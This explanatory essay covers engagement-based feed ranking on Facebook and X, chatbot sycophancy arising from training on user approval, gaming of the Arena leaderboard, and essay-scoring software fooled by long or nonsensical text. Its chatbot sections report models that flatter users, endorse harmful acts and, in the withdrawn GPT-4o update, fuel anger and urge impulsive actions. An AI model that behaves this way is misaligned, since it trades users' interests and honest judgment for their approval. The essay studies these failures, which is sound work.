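In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked tweets using ten kinds of engagement, including reposting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). The model learns the probability of each kind of engagement from past behavior, but people at the company choose how much weight each kind gets in the ranking.

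In January 2018, Facebook made one of its largest changes to these priorities. Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the News Feed would prioritize posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people". Internally, Facebook scored these "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, with points and ranked the feed to maximize the total. Using company documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported the point values in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. They also reported 30 points for a reply to an event invitation, whereas CNN reported 15.

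The table applies three of these weights to two invented posts, using the number of actions the model expects from every 1,000 viewers.

| Action | Points each | Photo of a new puppy | Attack on a politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 200 | 20 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 10 | 60 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 4 | 40 |
| **Total points** | | **370** | **1,520** |

The attack post scores four times as high as the puppy post, although the puppy post gets far more responses (214 against 120). A long enough insult in the comments earns as many points as a congratulation. According to CNN, a comment counted as "significant" if it had at least five different words or word fragments or, in some cases, a photo or video.

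Facebook could also adjust the total for how well people knew each other. CNN reports a multiplier of 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Even if everyone arguing about the politician were a stranger, that post would still score 456, more than the puppy post.

### What Facebook's staff found

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the change was meant to improve users' well-being by encouraging contact with friends and family over passive viewing. The documents show that Facebook was also responding to a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017, and to staff fears that people would eventually leave.

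The new formula mostly worked by the company's own measures. People spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests run in August 2018. Users also found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

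Publishers and political parties adapted to the formula. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while self-care articles and animal stories struggled. One BuzzFeed post about white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen, but Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints elsewhere. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

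The parties gave these explanations themselves, and they had reason to blame Facebook for their tone. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. Still, a party seems unlikely to volunteer that it had become nastier if the formula had made no difference.

Staff traced much of the problem to reshares, which contained a disproportionate amount of misinformation and violent content. The formula gave a post extra credit if the model predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In spring 2020 Facebook reduced this credit for posts about civic issues and health, after early tests showed that this limited false content. The integrity team, which worked on content quality, wanted to extend the change. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch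 it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", so the change could not launch if it substantially reduced the proxy metric it was meant to correct.

### Cutting the weight of anger

Facebook gave "love", "sad" and "wow" reactions five points each, the same as "angry". Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported that Facebook used these reactions as signals to push more emotional and provocative content. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* noted that Zuckerberg had encouraged people to use the angry face on posts they didn't like. A reaction from someone who followed that advice would have counted as much in the post's favor as five likes.

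In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Managers dropped a proposal that year to lower the weights given to reactions. The company later cut the weight of a reaction to 1.5 likes and eventually set the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Users then saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before, according to documents described by Nieman Lab (2021).

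This is evidence that a bad weight can stay in place for years without benefiting even the company, but it concerns only one weight. In the invented example, giving the attack no points for its 60 reactions lowers its score from 1,520 to 1,220, because most of its points come from comments.

Facebook also tried lowering the scores of individual bad posts, but this often failed. A few posts had scores as high as a billion, so even a demotion that cut their scores in half left them at the top of the feed.

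### An audit of Twitter

Facebook's documents show what its employees believed, but outsiders could not check their analysis. Milli and colleagues ran an independent test on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 US users, whose browsers collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

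This comparison accounts for whom people choose to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets however the feed is ordered, so the researchers wanted to know what the ranking added.

Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. An earlier version of the paper reported that 46% of the algorithm's political tweets and 38% of the chronological ones expressed hostility toward the political opponents of the tweet's author. People also felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their own political opponents after reading the algorithm's choices. The researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets, and its judgments of their content gave similar results.

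For each tweet, the survey asked whether the person wanted to be shown tweets like it. Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what users said they wanted overall, and a misleading one for political tweets.

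Milli and colleagues then used these answers to simulate a feed, keeping the ten tweets each person had rated best out of roughly 20. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility toward the reader's own side and about the same amount toward the other side.

Ranking by stated preference could create an echo chamber, whereas the engagement-based feed raised the share of political tweets from the other side from 11% to 16%. The researchers avoided most of this problem in their simulation by putting less hostile tweets first when a user rated several equally. The simulation may also exaggerate the risk because it had only 20 tweets to choose from, and people might welcome civil posts from opponents if the feed could find some.

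### Users' values and the weight of a reply

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with people's broader values instead of their opinions of single posts. The researchers recruited 715 US users of X in September and October 2024 and used a questionnaire to rank 19 basic values for each user, such as caring, achievement and tradition. A language model identified which values each post expressed.

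The researchers looked at posts from accounts people followed and measured which values made a post more likely to appear in "For You", the feed X's algorithm ranks. They compared these results with users' own values using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. People had chosen accounts that broadly reflected their values, with an average correlation of 0.30 for the posts available from those accounts, but the algorithm tended to amplify posts that didn't, with an average of −0.15.

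| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts users reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts users replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

A replication found a similar result for Democrats (−0.20) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04), so the mismatch looks fairly reliable for Democrats and close to zero for Republicans.

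Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are responsible. Only 6.8% of the recorded actions were replies, but X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people reply to posts that offend them, the algorithm learns to show them more such posts, which attract more replies. This would be a feedback loop much like the one in predictive policing.

The explanation is plausible but rests on little data. The analysis of users' own behavior covered 961 actions by 149 people, which implies only about 65 replies. The study was observational, and the researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* went further than the paper, stating that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper's figures show that likes and reposts, which are far more common than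 replies, mostly go to content that matches people's values.

X may have since fixed part of the problem. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, said that X no longer favored replies in this way and that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait". According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he said X had multiplied the weight of a predicted reply by 15 when the post came from a friend, and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. He gave no data. Facebook's similar multipliers for closeness did not prevent its problems in 2018.

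A more direct remedy is to let people choose which values their feed should promote. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes controls for doing this and reports that the resulting feeds had almost no relation to X's own ranking. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could turn into "value echo chambers", a risk much like the one seen in the Twitter audit.

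### The case for trusting behavior

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say. Survey answers may not predict behavior, and people may say what they think a researcher wants to hear. Someone who says they want serious news but always opens celebrity gossip may be describing the person they would like to be. A reply to an opponent can also reflect a real preference, since some people enjoy arguing or think it is important.

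*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports interviews with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who wanted reliable news but often engaged with unreliable posts. Participants blamed the ranking for their behavior rather than defending it as what they really wanted. When asked to build a feed for an imaginary person, they produced one they considered better and more satisfying. The study cannot show how common this gap is, because the researchers excluded people whose stated preferences matched their behavior.

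Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make users more likely to keep coming back. If so, the conflict between engagement and survey answers is partly a conflict between users' quick reactions to single posts and their decisions months later about whether to keep using the app. But surveys can't fully replace engagement data, because few people answer them.

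### Do feeds change political attitudes?

Showing people more hostile content does not necessarily make them more hostile. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. The change substantially altered the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. In a related experiment, researchers cut 23,377 Facebook users' exposure to like-minded sources by about a third. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that this had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including polarization and belief in false claims.

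These large, careful experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a few months of engagement ranking makes people much more polarized. They are weaker evidence about longer exposure. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to a ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one shifted opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Among people who had been using the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

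One reason may be that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after ranking was turned off. An experiment that only turns ranking off would miss such an effect. Neither turning ranking on nor turning it off changed affective polarization, or how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other.

Chronological feeds are also an imprecise test, because they change everything about the ranking at once. Piccardi and colleagues, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), moved only hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds. After ten days, showing fewer of these posts warmed feelings toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that the feeds with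 fewer hostile posts slightly reduced time on the site and the number of likes.

### Feeds designed to be less hostile

The loss of engagement in that experiment was small, and two later experiments tested whether a redesigned feed could avoid it altogether. For a 2026 paper in Nature, William Brady and colleagues used Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. They randomly assigned 2,000 US users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed them in chronological order. The third reduced the reach of the most prolific posters and of toxic posts, and favored posts likely to lead to constructive discussion.

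The engagement-based feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. The redesigned feed reduced exposure to toxic and outraged posts, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. The redesigned feed combined several changes, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect came from limiting extreme posters. Bluesky's users also lean left, and a feed that suits them might not suit people on a larger platform.

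*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer test with less encouraging results. For up to six months, a browser extension gave 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives, which promoted, for example, constructive posts, reliable news or content likely to appeal to both parties. On average, the alternatives reduced the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other party by about 1.5 points out of 100.

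Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. These changes amount to seconds, so the business cost looks small, at least on desktop computers. But participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, the reverse of the Bluesky result. A feed can improve political relations without users liking it more, and a company that replaced engagement with either aim would still be using a proxy for the other.

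### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in how they had designed their products and ordered them to pay $6 million to a young woman who said that compulsive use of those products since childhood had damaged her mental health. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, and the case went to appeal in July.

The verdict concerned harm to one user from the products as a whole. The jury did not separately decide whether ranking posts by engagement was negligent, or whether engagement is a poor measure of what people want. A company could respond by changing features that keep children scrolling without changing the weights in its ranking formula.

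## Chatbots trained on user approval

Training a chatbot on user approval changes what it writes, whereas a social media feed selects from posts that people have already written. ChatGPT and similar systems learn partly from people's judgments of their answers, and people sometimes prefer an answer that flatters them to one that would help.

### How ratings become a reward

Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text and train it on examples of good answers. To improve it further, they need a way to score any answer it produces. Nobody can write a formula for helpfulness, so developers ask people to compare answers.

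A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, r. The usual method assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

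If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. If one response leads by a point, the predicted chance that a rater prefers it is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

The next step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the software adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person has to read these answers, so the chatbot can train on far more of them than people could rate. Developers usually penalize the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behavior.

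This process can turn raters' mild preference into a strong tendency in the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot initially answers a question frankly half the time and with flattery the other half. If 60% of raters prefer the flattering answer, its score will be about 0.41 higher. With a penalty of strength β, optimal training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.41/β).

| Penalty strength β | Share of flattering answers after training |
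|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

Four in ten raters wanted the frank answer, but with a weak penalty users would almost never see it.

Approval is also a poor guide to whether an answer helped. Someone who shares a business plan may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant, then lose their savings on it a year later. Users rate answers long before they see the outcome, and often can't tell whether an answer is correct. Researchers call the behavior that results from training on these ratings sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as tailoring responses to evaluators' quirks without improving the responses.

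Researchers disagree about how much the ratings contribute to sycophancy. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) cites *How RLHF amplifies sycophancy* (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on such ratings). The title of *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which measures sycophancy across the stages of training, suggests that the ratings are not at fault. Both views could be partly right, since training can greatly exaggerate a modest preference in the ratings.

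### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The more detailed of the company's two accounts, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that its models learn from several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and user approval.

The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI combined it with other changes, including some to the chatbot's memory of past conversations, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. The company believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

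A modest change in weights can make a flattering answer score higher than a frank one. Suppose the frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while the flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the total weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.71 to 0.62. At 50%, the flattering answer does, 0.70 to 0.65.

OpenAI decided to launch the new model after its automated tests generally looked good and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they had no test results to support them because OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy.

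The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it checked for user approval, which OpenAI had already used in training the model. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. Impact Pro had looked nearly unbiased for a similar reason when its evaluators tested it against cost.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained the model had become obsequious. OpenAI found that the model was also validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

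The explanation is plausible, but it comes from OpenAI itself, which called it an early assessment. The company gave no results from removing the changes one at a time, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal contributed to the problem.

OpenAI said in its shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. YouTube had made a similar change years earlier. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy, but someone can remain satisfied with a chatbot that keeps telling them they are right.

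In its new release rules, OpenAI committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user trials look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgment. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates.

### What sycophancy does to people's judgment

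*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) examines how common sycophancy is and how it affects people's judgment. The researchers first tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to measure how often each endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

On 3,027 general requests for advice, human responses endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. Another test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict. The community had decided that the poster was in the wrong in every selected case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. On 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

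These percentages leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. For a typical model, only 885 of the replies to the advice questions and 1,432 of the replies about harmful acts counted. When the models took a side, they endorsed actions much more often than people did, but the figures do not mean that they endorsed nearly half of all the harmful acts.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person in a conflict whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized that person's behavior. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set to be either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial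 models do.

The table shows how average ratings differed between people who got sycophantic replies and people who did not.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labeled human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

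When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones. Neither the tone nor the label significantly changed the effects on judgment, so telling people that advice comes from an AI may not protect them.

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a chatbot on those ratings, or on return visits, would reward the same replies that made people less willing to apologize.

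The experiments compared endorsement only with disapproval, with no neutral condition, so part of each difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. In the live chat, no one independently judged who was right. Cheng and colleagues explained in a 2025 version of the paper that they had deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, and some participants may have had good reason to feel justified. All three experiments measured what people thought and intended just afterward, not what they later did.

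### Measuring and reducing sycophancy

Cheng and colleagues studied what they call social sycophancy, the affirmation of a user's actions and self-image. Most earlier tests measured agreement with a stated claim, so they can classify a flattering reply as not sycophantic. For example, if someone writes that they think they did something wrong, the reply "You did what's right for you" contradicts them but still flatters them.

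Many tests for sycophancy now exist. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes one that records how quickly a model changes its position when a user keeps pushing. Another, used in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, distinguishes a model that abandons a correct answer under pressure, which is a fault, from one that abandons an incorrect answer, which is not. Penalizing every change of answer would produce a stubborn chatbot, and *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing sycophancy can damage a model's ability to respond to good evidence.

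Training language models to be warm can also make them less accurate and more sycophantic, according to an April 2026 Nature paper cited in *Pander Score* (2026). In Cheng's experiments, a warm tone made little difference to readers when the content stayed the same. Training for warmth seems riskier because it can change the content too.

### Leaderboards ranked by votes

Developers also compete for approval in public. On Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site gives each model i a strength πᵢ and estimates the strengths from all the votes:

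P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

This is the reward model's formula with π = e^r, used to score whole models instead of single answers. Arena reports the results on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. A high rank attracts press coverage and customers, which gives companies a reason to build models that win votes.

Meta did this in spring 2025 with a version of Llama 4 that did well on the leaderboard but was not the model it released to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the operators published more than 2,000 of the entry's contests, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The public version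 entered the leaderboard in 32nd place, according to *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 variants privately before the Llama 4 release. Companies could try many versions under false names and publish only the score of the one they released. Picking the highest of several noisy scores favors models that scored well by luck, a case of regressional Goodhart. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them.

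Arena replied that the two scores were within each other's margins of error. It estimated that testing 50 variants would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes came in. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggested much larger gains, but they reported about 100 points for 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 for 20 in another. Arena also objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena's leaderboard.

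Arena is right that fresh votes remove the effect of luck. However, fresh votes do not help if a company selects or trains a model for features that voters like but that make it no more useful, because new voters will probably like those features too. Willison objected that the operators had not answered the paper's main point, that companies could hide the scores of failed variants and so had an incentive to game the system.

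Singh and colleagues also tested how much a developer could gain from the prompts and answers that Arena collects. They trained three copies of a small model, changing only the share of Arena data in the training mix.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard consists of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Arena pointed out that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment involved no human votes. The gain might also be a real improvement on the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask, which MMLU would not measure. Still, the experiment shows that a model can score much higher on a test built to match the leaderboard without learning more facts.

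Arena has since tightened its rules. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, a score from private testing stays preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. If a company offers a model on Arena before its public release, the released version must be identical to the one on Arena. These rules deal with lucky scores and substitutions like Meta's. Companies may still test several variants privately, and Arena still shares conversations with them to help improve their models.

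### Lawsuits against OpenAI

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's behavior. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) describes the case as bringing chatbot sycophancy before a jury. In November 2025, lawyers filed seven more cases for six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to an Associated Press report by Ortutay (2025), these plaintiffs say OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them.

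State governments followed in late 2026 with broader claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued the company on October 14, making many allegations like those Meta had recently settled over teenagers' use of social media. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more private suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. In November, California's attorney general accused OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

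The seven cases from November 2025 bear most directly on approval as a proxy, because they concern what OpenAI knew about sycophancy when it released GPT-4o in May 2024, almost a year before the update it withdrew. If the plaintiffs prove that OpenAI received the alleged warnings, that would mean the problem began well before the company added the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

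## Automated essay scores that reward length and vocabulary

Essay-scoring software is trained on human grades, much as a chatbot's reward model is trained on human ratings. It measures features that tend to accompany high grades, such as length and unusual vocabulary. Students can learn to include those features without writing any better.

### Ellis Page's approximations

Ellis Page began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. He separated the qualities that matter to a human judge, such as apt word choice, from the measurements a computer could use to approximate them, such as the proportion of uncommon words. He called the qualities "trins", for intrinsic, and the measurements "proxes".

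Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* describes a first trial on 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12. At least four teachers judged each essay, and the program measured 30 proxes. The table shows how strongly some of them correlated with the teachers' judgments.

| Measurement | Correlation with teachers' judgments |
|---|---|
| Average word length | 0.51 |
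| Number of common words | −0.48 |
| Number of commas | 0.34 |
| Length of essay | 0.32 |
| Spelling errors | −0.21 |
| Number of paragraphs | 0.06 |

A weighted combination of all 30 had a correlation of 0.71. Page then compared the program with four teachers on 138 essays that had not been used to set the weights. Correlations between pairs of the five sets of scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and the program agreed with the teachers about as well as they agreed with each other.

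The program did equally well on qualities it could not detect. In a second trial, teachers rated 256 essays on separate traits. After a correction for chance, the same 30 measurements correlated at 0.66 with the ratings for creativity and 0.64 with those for mechanics. Yet the program largely ignored word order, so a shuffled essay might have received much the same grade.

### How e-rater produces a score

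Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE exam for graduate school applicants, has used a program called e-rater to score essays since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version with ten features. Four are error rates for grammar, usage, mechanics and style. A fifth compares the essay's structure with a standard five-paragraph essay, and a sixth measures the average length of its parts, such as main points and supporting ideas. Two more measure how rare and how long the words are. The last two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of essays already scored by people.

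The software converts each feature to a standardized value z, which is its distance from the average in standard deviations. It then multiplies each value by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = a + b(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀)

Developers can choose the weights that best predict human scores or have experts set the weights. They also scale the automated scores to have the same average and spread as a human rater's.

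Structure and the length of the essay's parts generally had the largest weights. The two features that compared vocabulary were the closest the software came to judging content, and they averaged 15% of the total weight. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a study of ETS's classroom scoring product in which content explained only 1% to 6% of the variation in scores.

Attali and Burstein tried to make e-rater's features fairly independent of essay length, but length can still affect the score indirectly. A later version of e-rater counted an essay's parts and measured their average length. Multiplying the two gives the essay's total length, so an essay that does well on both is long.

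### Why a word counter can agree with people

Developers usually judge these programs by how well they agree with human raters. A common measure is quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the two sets of scores) / (average squared difference if the scores were paired at random)

Quadratic weighted kappa squares the difference between two scores, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point one. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. ETS recommended a minimum kappa of 0.7 for its automated scores, according to *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), a collection of ETS research summaries.

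Suppose a program gives one point per 100 words, rounded to the nearest whole point.

| Essay | Words | Human score | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 210 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 390 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 400 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 420 | 5 | 4 |

The average squared difference between the human and program scores is 0.5. If we pair every human score with every program score, the average is 2. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75, which exceeds ETS's minimum even though the program cannot distinguish a 3 from a 5.

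Length works as a proxy for writing quality because people who write well can usually write more in a timed test. Attali and Burstein acknowledge that a program using length alone could agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other. "Clearly, such a system is not valid," they write. Measuring agreement with kappa does not solve this problem, because kappa equals correlation when two sets of scores have the same average and spread, and e-rater's developers scaled its scores to match a human rater's.

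E-rater did very well by this standard. On essays for 113 GRE topics that asked for an opinion on an issue, its scores correlated at 0.79 with a human rater's, compared with 0.74 between two human raters.

ETS also tested whether the scores reflected writing ability outside the exam. About 1,700 prospective graduate students took the GRE writing test and submitted two pieces of their college coursework, which trained raters scored. One human rater's GRE scores correlated only modestly with the coursework scores (0.31), and e-rater's correlated less (0.24). In a later evaluation, e-rater's scores generally correlated more strongly than human scores did with measures such as undergraduate grades and other GRE sections.

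### ETS invites experts to fool e-rater

For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited writing experts and others to submit essays that the e-rater software would score higher or lower than they deserved. They gave participants a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it looked for.

Wendler and Bridgeman report that 27 people submitted 63 essays. Of the 30 essays written to get an unfairly high automated score, 26 did, and eight of those scored at least two points above the human score on a six-point scale. Only 10 of the 24 essays written to get an unfairly low score did so.

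The table compares these essays with the ones in the study of 1,700 students, which the same researchers conducted at about the same time.

| Scores within one point of each other | Ordinary test essays | Essays written to fool e-rater |
|---|---|---|
| Two human raters | 99% | 92% |
| e-rater and a human rater | 93% | 65% |

The most successful trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. Rambling or illogical essays also fooled e-rater if they contained relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. The sample was small and the writers knew far more about e-rater than most students would, but the results show that its agreement with human raters on ordinary essays guaranteed little about how it would score essays written to trick it. ETS later programmed e-rater to send repetitive essays to human raters.

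### BABEL's fluent nonsense

In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing programs at MIT, and three undergraduates built a program that wrote meaningless essays. They called it the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. Given up to three keywords, it produced grammatical-looking sentences full of rare words, such as "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

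The team based BABEL largely on ETS's published description of e-rater and finished it in four weeks. For *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020), Perelman submitted essays generated by BABEL to a GRE practice website that used e-rater. He made the essays longer by generating two from the same keywords and mixing their paragraphs at random. Of 38 scored essays, 16 received a 6, the top score, and none received less than a 4. All but two of the top-scoring essays had between 950 and 999 words, just under the limit of 1,000. Another essay received a 0, with a message that it was off topic and too long to score accurately.

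The experiment is strong evidence that e-rater could not recognize meaning. In the real exam a person also read every essay, so the experiment does not show that a student could have received a 6 on the GRE this way.

ETS responded with a filter, described in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). The model distinguished BABEL's essays from genuine ones with 100% accuracy. It flagged only 76 of 434,656 essays from real exams, and human experts had given each of those 76 a score of 1 or judged it impossible to score. Cahill et al. argued that no student was likely to write such incoherent text in an exam.

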